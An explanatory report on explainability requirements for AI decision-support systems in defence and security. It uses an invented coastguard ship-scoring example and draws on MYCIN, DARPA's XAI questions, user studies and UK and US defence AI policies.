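# Explainability criteria for AI decision support in security and defence

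## What a decision-support system recommends and what explaining it means

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who then makes the decision. Navies, coastguards and security teams use such systems to choose which ships to inspect, which computer alerts to investigate and which plans to pursue. Explainability criteria are the requirements that a buyer or builder sets for what users must be able to find out about a recommendation, chiefly why the system recommended one option and rejected another.

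The need for a human decision separates these systems from autonomous weapons, which have had most of the diplomatic attention. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports how Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished the two at a panel that year. She said that a decision-making system can connect its data processing directly to the use of force, whereas a decision-support system needs a human to turn its output into action. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* by excluding missile guidance and the control of drone swarms from their review.

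Some decision-support systems only describe a situation, such as by marking vehicles on a satellite image, while others recommend what to do about it. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at Thales who sat on the same panel, thought recommending actions was much harder for current systems. He also thought it was riskier, because an analyst can check the image and catch a wrong label, but there is less human checking once the machine selects the actions. Recommendations therefore need more explanation than detections.

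### From data to a ranked list

Most systems that recommend things work in the same basic stages. They take in data from sensors, records and reports. Developers and their software then merge the feeds, standardise the formats, attach labels and flag gaps. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019) calls this stage data conditioning and notes that, by some accounts, it takes up nearly 80% of the time spent building an application. Algorithms use the conditioned data to assemble the candidates, which are the options the system could recommend. They score each candidate, apply any rules that no score can override, and sort what remains into a list. A person then reads the list and decides.

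Around New Year 2025, the Joint Expeditionary Force, a UK-led partnership of ten northern European countries, activated Nordic Warden after reported damage to an undersea cable in the Baltic. According to the UK Government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the software uses several sources, including the transponder signals ships use to broadcast their position, to calculate the risk posed by each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest. If it finds a potential risk, it warns the member countries and NATO allies. The announcement does not explain how the software calculates risk or whether its warnings include reasons.

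A company's cyber-security team uses a system with the same structure. The data are login records, network traffic and reports from software on each laptop, and the candidates are alerts. A model scores each alert by how likely it is to indicate a real intrusion, a rule removes the alerts that the company's own scheduled scans set off, and an analyst works from the top of a queue that is usually too long to finish in one shift.

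Military planning differs because the system can also create the options it ranks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate, evaluate and rank alternative courses of action, which are plans for reaching the commander's objective. A tanker is in the Channel whether or not any software detects it, but a route around the enemy's flank is on the list only if the software generated it. A planner who asks why the list leaves out that route may learn that the system never scored it.

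### Four ships and two boarding teams

Take an invented system that advises a coastguard with two boarding teams. For every ship in the area the system checks four signs and adds up a score, counting each sign only if it is present:

z = −4 + 2.0 (transponder silent) + 1.5 (call at a listed port) + 1.0 (recent change of owner) + 1.5 (cargo papers do not match draught)

A listed port is one on the coastguard's watch list. Draught is how deep the hull sits in the water, which gives away how heavily the ship is loaded. The system then converts the score into a probability that an inspection would find a violation:

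p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

This formula turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when z is zero. A ship with none of the four signs has z = −4 and a probability of about 0.02. Each further point multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), so a silent transponder alone multiplies them by more than seven. A ship is eligible for boarding if p ≥ 0.5, but a legal rule excludes foreign state vessels whatever their score.

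| Ship | Signs present | z | p | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | silent transponder, listed port, new owner | 0.5 | 0.62 | accepts |
| B | silent transponder, new owner | −1.0 | 0.27 | rejects: p is below 0.5 |
| C | silent transponder, listed port, papers do not match | 1.0 | 0.73 | accepts |
| D | irrelevant: foreign state vessel | any | any | rejects: legal rule |

The system recommends A and C, with C ranked first. It rejects B and D for different reasons. More evidence against B could make it eligible, but no amount of evidence would make D eligible. A shortage of teams could also exclude a ship, but here there are two teams for the two eligible ships. If a third ship had cleared 0.5, the lowest-ranked of the three would have been rejected, even with no change in its own record.

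A ship needs at least three signs to be eligible under the formula, and any three are enough, because the three smallest weights add up to 4.0 and the two largest to 3.5. The differences between the weights therefore affect only the order of the list.

The numbers are made up, but the signs resemble those enforcers look for. *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet* (Tua) reports that the tanker Tifani had its transponder switched off when US forces approached it in April 2026. British forces boarded the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel two months later. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026) lists what was odd about it: a new name in early 2025, a flag that Cameroon had just withdrawn, and a declared destination given variously as Port Said and India.

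Inputs like these can be false. The Insider's *"Shadow fleet" vessels found to have remote control and data deletion software* reports that US specialists who examined seized tankers found several with more than one transponder aboard, and in one case equipment for switching between ship names. A ship that broadcasts under a false name is still transmitting, so the invented system would give it no points for silence.

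### Who accepts and who follows

The system accepts a candidate if it recommends it, and otherwise rejects it. The user then follows or overrules the recommendation. Loose language tends to confuse these two choices. In the case of ship A, the system has accepted it, but a commander who has just read a report that a storm carried away A's aerial may overrule the recommendation and keep the team aboard.

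Using separate verbs for what the system does and what the commander does helps when something goes wrong. Suppose the coastguard boards A and finds nothing. The system accepted a ship it should ideally have rejected, which is a matter for whoever chose the signs and weights. The commander followed a wrong recommendation, perhaps because of training, time pressure, or a screen that showed only 0.62. These faults need different fixes. They can also be expensive, because a navy owes compensation to a vessel it visits on suspicions that prove unfounded, as Tua notes, drawing on the legal scholar James Kraska. In 2026 the trade publication The Maritime Executive ran a story titled *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

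Rejections are harder to keep in view than acceptances, because they ask nothing of the user. A commander who sends the teams to A and C has also gone along with the rejection of B, perhaps without ever learning that B was a candidate. Nobody can overrule a rejection they have not seen. (Nor does the coastguard find out whether the rejection was right, since no one goes aboard B to look.)

### What counts as an explanation

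*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as the "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Many specifications could start from this definition, which is deliberately broad. The first principle requires only that a system supply some kind of explanation. Two others require that the intended audience understand the explanation and that it correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for. A contract that asks only for "explanations" therefore secures just the first principle, which even a false and incomprehensible explanation would satisfy.

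For a user making a decision, the useful explanation is why the system recommends a particular candidate. It recommends A because three signs (a silent transponder, a call at a listed port and a recent change of owner) bring A's score to 0.5, above the threshold of zero, because no rule excludes A, and because a team is free. The commander can check each of these reasons against other information and object to any of them.

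Transparency about the system as a whole is different from explaining a single recommendation. NIST's AI risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, uses the word "transparency" for the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. That covers design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system. This information matters to an auditor, but even if the coastguard published the formula, the training records and the minutes of every meeting, a commander would still not know which of the four signs ship A had shown.

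The vocabulary is not fully settled. The risk framework distinguishes transparency ("what happened"), explainability ("how") and interpretability ("why"). Phillips and colleagues, at the same institute, use "explanation" for evidence about both outputs and processes. A buyer who writes "the system shall be explainable" therefore lets the supplier choose the definition. A safer requirement lists the questions that users must be able to get answered.

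Evidence that a system is accurate is distinct from an explanation of its recommendation. Phillips and colleagues separate decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation describes how the system reached that judgment. Either can fail without the other. If the probabilities in the ship example are well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 ships scored at 0.62 will turn out to be in violation. The other 38 or so will not, yet each can come with a true explanation of why the system accepted it. Conversely, the system might be right about C while its display cites a change of owner that never took place.

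Explanations are useful even when the accuracy figures are good, because those figures give the rate of error over many ships and can't show whether tonight's ship is one of the errors. The commander may have the missing information, such as the report about the aerial, but can use it only after learning that the recommendation relied heavily on the silent transponder, without which A would have had two signs and no recommendation.

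Accuracy figures are often unavailable in military planning. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. An explanation of how a system ranked three plans is not evidence that the first would work, but when test results are missing, it is tempting to accept a fluent explanation in their place.

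### MYCIN and the rules it could print

The demand for explanations is about as old as decision support. Wood and colleagues date the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them by hand from intricate decision trees. MYCIN, one of the best-known programs of that decade, advised physicians on infectious diseases. It was an expert system, meaning its knowledge consisted of if-then rules taken from specialists. One rule was that if an organism is round and Gram-negative (it fails to keep a certain laboratory stain), there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

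MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command to display the rule under consideration in LISP, a programming language. The team then noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis turned RULE into a WHY command and added a HOW command.

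*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, revised from a 1977 paper) shows how the two commands, WHY and HOW, work in MYCIN. When the program prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, then the conditions it has already established and the rule that still needs the answer. A second WHY moves up a level and gives the reason the program needs the category. HOW moves down and shows how the program established a particular fact. For the Gram stain, it prints that the physician supplied the information in answer to question 11. MYCIN could produce these explanations because it kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the clause at which any rule failed.

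That record could also explain rejections. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN printed the one rule that could have reached that conclusion and the clause that blocked it, because the organism had to be round and this one was a rod. Forty years later, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included the same kind of question, "why not something else?", among the user questions for its explainable-AI programme. The University of Texas at Austin's *Explanation*, a course note on MYCIN's general-purpose successor EMYCIN, describes the method as finding the rules that match the conclusion and reporting the first clause that is false. If a rule had three false clauses, the user would therefore see only one, and would be wrong to treat it as the full explanation.

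MYCIN's explanations had a deeper limit, which its developers acknowledged. The program could display a rule but not the medical reasons for believing it, so a physician who doubted the rule was just shown the rule again. Similarly, the ship formula shows that a recent change of owner adds 1.0 to the score, but not why a sale should make a ship suspicious. Physicians still wanted explanations. According to the retrospective, a survey of 200 physicians found that high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. This is evidence of what physicians wanted, which is weaker than evidence that explanations improved their decisions.

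Machine learning, as Wood and colleagues describe it, moved the development of decision support from writing rules by hand towards training on large volumes of data. Systems could now pick up patterns that no specialist had written down, but MYCIN's method of explanation no longer worked. MYCIN translated the rule it had just run, whereas a deep neural network has no such rules, only a great many numerical weights, few of which correspond to anything a boarding officer would recognise. Developers can keep the model small enough to read, or apply a second procedure to explain a model that nobody can read. The ship formula is readable, since a coastguard could fit its weights to past inspections and still print the whole formula on one line. A large network could also be printed in full, but the printout would not help anyone on the bridge.

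## Working out who will ask the system what

A buyer who specifies explanations as a list of questions must first work out what to ask. The supplier will usually suggest some questions, but they tend to be ones the software can already answer. For example, if the model comes with a bar chart of its inputs, the supplier is likely to suggest "which inputs mattered most?" The buyer can get a different list by starting from the users. For each person who relies on a recommendation, the buyer writes down what that person has to decide, which facts could change the decision, and how much time there is. Every fact that could change the decision becomes a question, phrased as that person would phrase it.

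In the coastguard example, the commander has to decide whether to send a team to ship A. The report about A's broken aerial could change that decision, so the commander needs to ask which signs the recommendation depends on. The name of the method that fitted the weights would not affect the decision, so that is a question for someone else. The buyer can then check published question lists for anything missed, and interviews show which questions users really have.

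### DARPA's six questions

A common starting point is the list from DARPA's explainable-AI programme. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented it to prospective contractors. The user he had in mind depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions, and needs to understand the reasons for them in order to trust and manage the system appropriately. That user should be able to ask six things:

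- **"Why did you do that?"** This demands the reasons for one particular recommendation, such as the three signs that ship A showed.
- **"Why not something else?"** This demands a comparison with an alternative, and the user has to be able to say which one. A commander may want to know why the system put forward A rather than B, or why it recommended boarding A at all when the team could stay in port.
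- **"When do you succeed?"** This demands a track record broken down by type of case. An overall success rate doesn't show whether the system does as well with fishing boats as with tankers.
- **"When do you fail?"** This demands the conditions that cause errors and the direction of the errors. The coastguard's system will miss some ships that broadcast under false names and will raise false alarms over ships with broken aerials.
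- **"When can I trust you?"** This demands that the user be able to apply the track record to tonight's ship. Two ships can have the same score while one of them has a much thinner file.
- **"How do I correct an error?"** This demands a way to act. A commander should be able to enter the broken aerial and see a new score, and should also have a route to whoever sets the weights, because a wrong weight affects every ship.

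Gunning's slides pair each question with what the user should be able to say afterwards, such as "I understand why not". The question of how to correct an error is paired with "I know why you erred", which means the user can diagnose the error but not necessarily correct it. Gunning put "perhaps" beside the aim of conveying how to correct mistakes, and his evaluation scheme lists correctability as extra credit. A buyer who wants users to be able to correct errors should therefore make that a separate requirement.

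*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) also describes needs that the six questions don't cover. In one example, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that searches very large data sets. The analyst must discard its many false alarms and judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts a hypothesis they already hold. "Why did you do that?" brings out the evidence for the system's conclusion, but the analyst also needs to ask what counts against it. None of the six questions covers where the data came from.

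### What other lists add

Brian Lim and Anind Dey drew up their intelligibility questions for context-aware applications, software that adapts to a person's surroundings, such as a messaging program that guesses whether its owner is busy. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009) and related work, they include "why" and "why not", as DARPA does, and add questions about what inputs the system uses, what outputs it can produce and how certain it is. They also add "what if", for trying out a change to the inputs, and "how to", for finding out what would produce a given result, which suit a user who wants to experiment. The questions cover the system's track record over many cases much less thoroughly, perhaps because the owner of a messaging program soon finds out whether it has guessed right.

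Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) extended this approach in *Questioning the AI*. They interviewed 20 designers of commercial AI products and compiled the XAI Question Bank, which groups users' likely questions by kind. Besides the kinds already mentioned, the bank covers the model's training data, performance and overall logic. It also separates two easily confused questions: what would have to change for the system to give a different result, and how much could change without affecting the result. Ship A has only the minimum three signs, so the answer to the second question is that none of them can be false.

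The bank is probably the best single checklist for a buyer who wants to avoid omissions. Its evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from designers of commercial products reporting what users ask. It includes little about opponents who feed the system false data, or about legal authority to act on the output.

*Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) starts from the opponent. Its six Ws (who, what, where, when, why and how) are questions for the designer to ask about explanations, so they work at a different level from DARPA's six. "Who" covers designers, users, analysts, defenders and attackers. "When" runs from design through daily use to the aftermath of an attack. "Where" is the place people will find the explanation, and Viganò and Magazzeni point out that users scroll past anything buried in a policy document.

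An answer that helps a legitimate user can also help an attacker. Viganò and Magazzeni cite a database that tells a user why it refused a query and which extra permissions would have let the query through. This answers "why not" very well, but it also shows an attacker which permissions to obtain. Their simpler example is a login page that reports a wrong password, which confirms to an intruder that the account exists. In the coastguard's case, a smuggler who learned that two signs never lead to a boarding would take care to show only two. Viganò and Magazzeni accept that withholding details makes an explanation incomplete and may stop it from serving its purpose, and they offer no general solution. A buyer therefore needs to note who may ask each question, because limiting the commander's answers to what a smuggler could safely read would defeat their purpose.

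*On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* (Paredes, Teze and colleagues, 2021) lists properties that explanations should have, and most of them can be turned into questions a user would ask. An explanation should take account of time, because attackers change their methods and earlier reasons may no longer hold ("What has changed since I last looked?"). It should identify what is abnormal about a case ("What is unusual here?"), reveal inconsistencies in the data or outputs ("Which sources disagree?"), and handle uncertainty ("How certain is this?"). It should also suit people who work with the system and give it feedback.

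The paper then compares 17 explanation methods against these properties. Ten of the 17 dealt with uncertainty, and none had any of the other four properties. Only six could give a contrastive explanation, which is an answer to "why this rather than that?" These counts reflect the authors' own judgment, and many of the methods were general-purpose techniques not designed for cyber-security. Whether an explanation suits human users also depends partly on the screen and the working routine, so an algorithm alone could hardly have that property. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a well-known explanation method will report a conflict between two sources, so the specification has to require it.

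### Explanations that sell

Online shops also explain their recommendations, and *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007) distinguishes seven aims for such explanations. Transparency means showing how the system works, and scrutability means letting users tell it that it is wrong. Effectiveness means helping users make good decisions, and efficiency means helping them decide faster. Persuasiveness means convincing users to try or buy something. The other two aims are trust and satisfaction.

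Persuasive explanations are a reasonable aim for a shop that recommends films. The seller wants the sale, and the buyer risks the price of a film and knows by the end of the evening whether the recommendation was good. A coastguard benefits from decision support when the commander can follow right recommendations and overrule wrong ones. A persuasive explanation can make the commander more likely to follow the right ones but unable to overrule the wrong ones.

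Suppose the system recommends 100 ships like A, of which 62 are in violation and 38 are not. The table gives invented figures for a commander who sees no explanation, a persuasive explanation, or an explanation that helps to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A good decision means following a right recommendation or overruling a wrong one.

| Explanation | Right ones followed (of 62) | Wrong ones followed (of 38) | Total followed | Good decisions |
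|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 70 | 68 |
| Persuasive | 60 | 36 | 96 | 62 |
| Discriminating | 58 | 8 | 66 | 88 |

The commander follows recommendations most often, and makes the worst decisions, when given the persuasive explanation. The discriminating explanation makes the commander follow them less often than no explanation would, so it would look like a failure to anyone who judged the system by how often users follow it. A supplier may well judge it that way, since a claim such as "our users follow 96% of recommendations" helps sell the system.

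Users also overrule recommendations that are right. Where the commander has extra information, such as the report about the aerial, the remedy is better evidence about each ship, because it also exposes the wrong recommendations, whereas persuasive wording makes right and wrong ones more convincing. There is a case for persuasion where the system is nearly always right, or where users can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. If the commander in the example couldn't tell them apart, following every recommendation would be the best policy available, but the coastguard would then have little reason to ask a commander to review them individually.

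Mistakes are also harder to learn from than in a shop, because nobody inspects the ships that the system rules out. And if a smuggler has planted false data, a persuasive explanation helps the smuggler.

Trust and satisfaction need similar care. Gunning's goal is for users to "appropriately trust" the system, which rules out trust that rises whether or not the system deserves it. Satisfaction is worth measuring because people ignore screens they hate, but a false explanation can satisfy a user completely. Transparency, scrutability and effectiveness apply to security work fairly easily, and so does efficiency, provided that users don't save time by skipping the checks.

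### What analysts and officials want to know

Lists written at a desk need to be tested with people who do the work. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven defence intelligence analysts but excluded the results from one whose role was very different. The other six worked on subjects including cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. The interviewer used the Critical Decision Method, in which an expert recounts one memorable task from start to finish. One researcher then sorted the statements into themes, and the analysts received diagrams of their own accounts to check.

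Four of the six analysts described keeping an audit trail from their judgments back to the source reports. Four talked about assessing their confidence in a hypothesis or its credibility, and four relied on colleagues to challenge their conclusions. Three noticed that a task needed doing because something had changed from the usual picture. The sample is tiny, and the analysts were describing their own work, not what they would ask a machine. Still, their habits can be turned into questions for a system: Which report does this come from? How credible is the source? What would a colleague say against it? What is normal for this ship? DARPA's list does not include provenance (the record of the sources and processing steps behind an output), which these analysts treated as routine.

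Hepenstal and colleagues also warn against software that extracts names and events from reports so that analysts no longer need to read them. Analysts learn what is normal by reading, and without that knowledge they would find it harder to notice the unusual. The form of an answer therefore matters as well as its content. A tick beside "transponder silent" saves time, but a chart of A's usual transmissions with tonight's gap marked also helps the analyst learn what is normal for ships.

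In *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) treat explanation as a way for two parties to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. They wrote the paper for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK's intelligence agencies partly fund. CREST's summary describes three levels at which features can be relevant. A "cluster" is a group of features that tend to occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action.

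The coastguard's formula supplies only the cluster of three signs that Ship A shows. The belief might be that smugglers buy old tankers through new companies and switch off the transponder before calling at a listed port. The policy would be the reason that belief warrants a boarding instead of, say, a radio call. A commander who asks "why A?" could be asking about the cluster, the belief or the policy, and an answer about the wrong one will sound evasive.

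The CREST summary then gives five guidelines: explanations should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit the audience, be interactive and, where necessary, give people something they can act on. These are sensible design advice but too general to serve as contract terms without a named user and decision. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* adds that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as how the system reached it. For the coastguard, one consequence of boarding A is that the team can't be anywhere else for several hours.

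Interaction was a major theme in a Pentagon-sponsored project on cyber protection teams, which defend US military networks. The researchers reviewed documents and held more than 20 interviews with team members and others involved in the work. They kept hearing that the military had vast amounts of incident data that nobody had time to analyse. They proposed software that would act as a junior analyst, matching past incidents with known weaknesses and known attackers and predicting an attacker's next move. A human planner, acting as the senior analyst, would have to brief the results up the chain of command and answer questions about them.

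That duty to brief others raises questions that a solitary user might never ask. The planner needs to know which data the software included and left out, why it treated another network as similar to this one, and what it assumed. The researchers showed mock-up screens to ten specialists in three sessions. The specialists liked the idea and consistently asked to be able to edit the information, for instance by adding a newly discovered weakness. Their approval of mock-ups is weak evidence of how a working system would perform. Their request for editing is more useful because it draws on knowledge of the network that no database contains.

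Senior officials have less time and different concerns. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied them in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, written for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the request of the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Thirty people took part in interviews and focus groups. A further 16 senior officials did a tabletop exercise about election security, using outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

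The officials were generally more confident in AI that identifies events than in AI that determines causes. They thought its outputs were useful for starting an investigation and directing the search for more information, but not enough on their own for high-stakes action. They also wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. In the ship example, they would accept "A's transponder fell silent at 02:10" more readily than "A went silent to hide a port call".

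This is in tension with the CREST guideline that explanations should include causes. The two can be reconciled if the screen shows the source of each statement. The system can report that the signs occurred and how much they added to the score, while the theory about smugglers appears under the name of the analyst or intelligence report it came from. The commander then gets a cause and knows whom to challenge about it.

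The officials in the exercise varied a great deal in how much technical detail they wanted. A minority asked how the model had been trained and evaluated and about its past performance. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut others out at times, and one participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting information in layers. The main assessment should make sense to a non-technical reader, and details of performance and limitations should be available on request, for example in an annex.

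*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a 2022 CETaS report by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, concluded that AI was likely to be most useful for processing, triaging and prioritising large volumes of data, and proposed ways of making technical detail accessible. The 2024 report goes further by suggesting how to reduce that detail as it passes up the chain of command. The analyst sees several error rates and the origin of the training data, reduces them to ratings of the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combines those into one rating of statistical confidence. A single rating is quick to read, but it can't show whether the doubt comes from a weak model or from one that has recently become erratic, so the underlying detail needs to remain available.

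CETaS warns that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching them. The study also excluded tactical and operational decisions. A minister can postpone a decision until an expert has given a briefing, but a coastguard commander may have to decide before a ship leaves the area. Layered presentation probably suits the commander even better because there is less time, but CETaS did not test that.

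### A matrix for the coastguard

The table below applies the method to the four ships. The times are assumed, and a real buyer would measure them by watching a shift.

| User and decision | Questions | Time available | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: is the case for A sound enough to pass on? | Which source reported each sign? Do any sources disagree? What is missing? What has changed since the last watch? Which ships only just missed the list? | 20 minutes a ship | Dated source for every sign; A's normal pattern; all candidates, including rejected ones |
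| Commander: does a team go to A? | Why A? Why not B? How sure is this? What would change the recommendation? | 2 minutes | One screen with the signs, the probability, any conflict between sources and the nearest rejected ship; the rest on request |
| Legal adviser: may the team board? | Which rule excluded D, and what shows that D is a state vessel? Did the system check the same rule for A? What evidence could we show a court? | 15 minutes | Wording and version of the rule; evidence of each ship's status; no weights unless asked |
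| Tester: is the system fit for use? | When does it succeed and fail? What happens if one input changes? Are its probabilities accurate? | Weeks before launch, days after each update | Whole formula; results by type of ship; freedom to run invented cases |
| Investigator: why did the team board an innocent ship? | What data did the system hold at the time? What did the screen show? Who followed or overruled what? Would the system have accepted the ship without the false sign? | Months | Unalterable record of inputs, software version, display and user actions |

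Most of the analyst's questions come from the habits that Hepenstal and colleagues recorded. "What is missing?" matters a lot for ship B. The only difference between the ships is that A has a recorded call at a listed port and B doesn't, and the formula treats an unknown port call the same as no port call. B could have called at a listed port without leaving a track while its transponder was silent, and its score should then equal A's. An analyst with 20 minutes can look for a satellite image of the port. The commander can't, but should at least see that the record of B's port calls has a gap.

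The commander's row is short because two minutes allow time for only a few answers. It includes "Why not B?" as a prompt because commanders may otherwise never see the rejected ships. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* suggests another reason to give the commander some explanation of the recommendation, which is that people rely on their own beliefs and hunches when a system offers none. The guide advises managers to make sure they can challenge both an output and the interpretations people put on it. Some of its other questions, such as how the system will change the processes a manager is accountable for, are for someone in an office ashore, and a buyer may want a separate row for the official who answers for the whole service.

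There is less evidence for the remaining rows. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guide from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, says that developers mostly need to understand the model as a whole, end users need explanations of individual decisions, and accident investigators need to find out why the system made particular decisions. The tester resembles Ward's developer but must also try to make the system fail. "What if" questions are useful for this. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021) gives the example of an applicant refused a bank loan. If the applicant could ask what would happen with lower outgoings, the answers would help to evaluate the model. A tester can do the same with ship A by removing the silent transponder, and should see the probability fall from 0.62 to 0.18.

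The legal adviser's row is based on what the job involves, because none of the studies above set out to ask lawyers what they wanted to know. Its content will depend on which laws apply. The commander only needs to know that a rule excludes D, but the adviser has to know whether the flag and ownership records really show a state vessel, because a smuggler would benefit from being mistaken for one.

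The investigator's questions are the easiest to leave out, because nobody asks them until months after delivery. By then the ship's record will have changed and the supplier may have updated the formula, so the answers will be available only if the system saved them on the night. The investigator's row therefore has to set out what the system must store before it sets out what the system must explain.

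The matrix has no row for the owner of ship A, who would also want to know why the coastguard boarded. Whatever the law entitles the owner to learn, the answer will differ from the commander's, for the reasons Viganò and Magazzeni give. The buyer should decide in advance who writes the owner's answer and what it leaves out.

An easy way to check a draft matrix is to take the last dozen cases in which commanders went against advice from software or a colleague, and write down what they knew that the adviser didn't. The matrix already covers the broken aerial under "What would change the recommendation?" Suppose another commander called off a boarding because the sea was too rough for the boat. No question in the matrix covers the weather, so the commander's row needs another: "Did the system consider whether a team could get aboard?"

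## What laws and defence policies demand

Rules about AI use the words "explainable", "transparent", "traceable" and "understandable" loosely, so a buyer has to work out what each rule demands. Suppose the coastguard's commander is looking at the system's recommendation about ship A. One rule may require the reasons for that recommendation, which are the three signs and the threshold they reached. Another may require only that the commander understand the system in general, for example that it counts four signs and is wrong about 38 of every 100 ships like A. A third may require records that let an auditor find out later which data and software version produced the recommendation.

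Defence policies mostly require records and a general understanding of how systems work. Requirements to give reasons in individual cases come mainly from civilian law and the professional standards of intelligence analysts.

### The British directive and its concession

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. It applies to every ministry project that includes AI. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice.

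One of its five ethical principles is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to achieve this. Paragraphs 59 to 65 require project teams to identify the groups that deal with the system and determine how much each needs to understand. Under the same paragraphs, explanations "should", rather than "must", suit each group's needs, and there should be mechanisms that give each group an appropriate level of understanding. Teams must take account of security, privacy and intellectual property. If they have good grounds for withholding something, they should find another way to achieve sufficient understanding.

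Paragraph 65 covers AI systems that use one another's outputs. If a separate image-recognition system estimated each ship's draught from photographs, the commander would need to know that the coastguard's formula would add 1.5 for a mistaken estimate just as it would for a correct one.

Paragraph 60 concedes that designers and operators may understand very well how a machine-learning system works in general and still find it "difficult or impossible" to explain one decision in human terms. It says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which makes testing critically important. On this view, people can judge whether a system is safe and worth using from its overall level of risk, even if nobody can explain a particular output.

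Testing can stand in for an explanation only if the sample is large enough. Suppose the coastguard boards 100 ships with A's score and finds 62 in violation. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 72%. Halving the margin to five points would take about 360 boardings. To test the system's rejections, the coastguard would also have to board ships like B. Under paragraph 76, teams should demonstrate that a system meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A buyer who accepts an unexplained system should ask the supplier for the sample size.

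The concession also has limits, which a supplier may not mention. Paragraph 60 says that the difficulty varies with the system and its use, and its example is a network of weights and biases, so it does not excuse the supplier of a four-term formula. Paragraph 42 adds that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, the project should identify the other sources of information and their provenance, to understand how much influence the AI has. That influence is large when a commander has only the system's list, because the commander then has little basis for overruling it.

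British civilian policy sets a higher standard. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* defines explainability as including how a system "arrived at an individual decision". JSP 936 lists an earlier Data Ethics Framework among its related guidance, so a defence buyer can reasonably ask for the civilian standard and require the supplier to justify any exception.

The directive's cover note calls many of its requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools are still in development. The more detailed Part 2 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. The Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook, published in 2026, supplies some of the missing practical guidance. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, the handbook includes templates for "model cards",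 short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. "System cards" do the same for the whole system, because a model card can't show risks that come from the model's surroundings. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat as risks change. Its section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the summary.

### Whether the American "traceable" principle still stands

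The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. GovCIO's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* notes that they were almost identical to those its advisory Defense Innovation Board had proposed. The principle on traceability requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This is weaker than the Associated Press's summary in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), which said that decisions made by automated systems should be "traceable" and so seems to require that someone can trace each decision. Under the full wording, a coastguard could comply by showing an auditor how it fitted the weights, even if it couldn't say which signs ship A had shown.

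The principle's current standing is uncertain. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memo which states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo neither mentions nor rescinds the 2020 principles. Its section on "Responsible AI" is about avoiding ideological tuning and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. But the memo orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with it, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the 2020 principles, since they rest on a memo rather than a statute.

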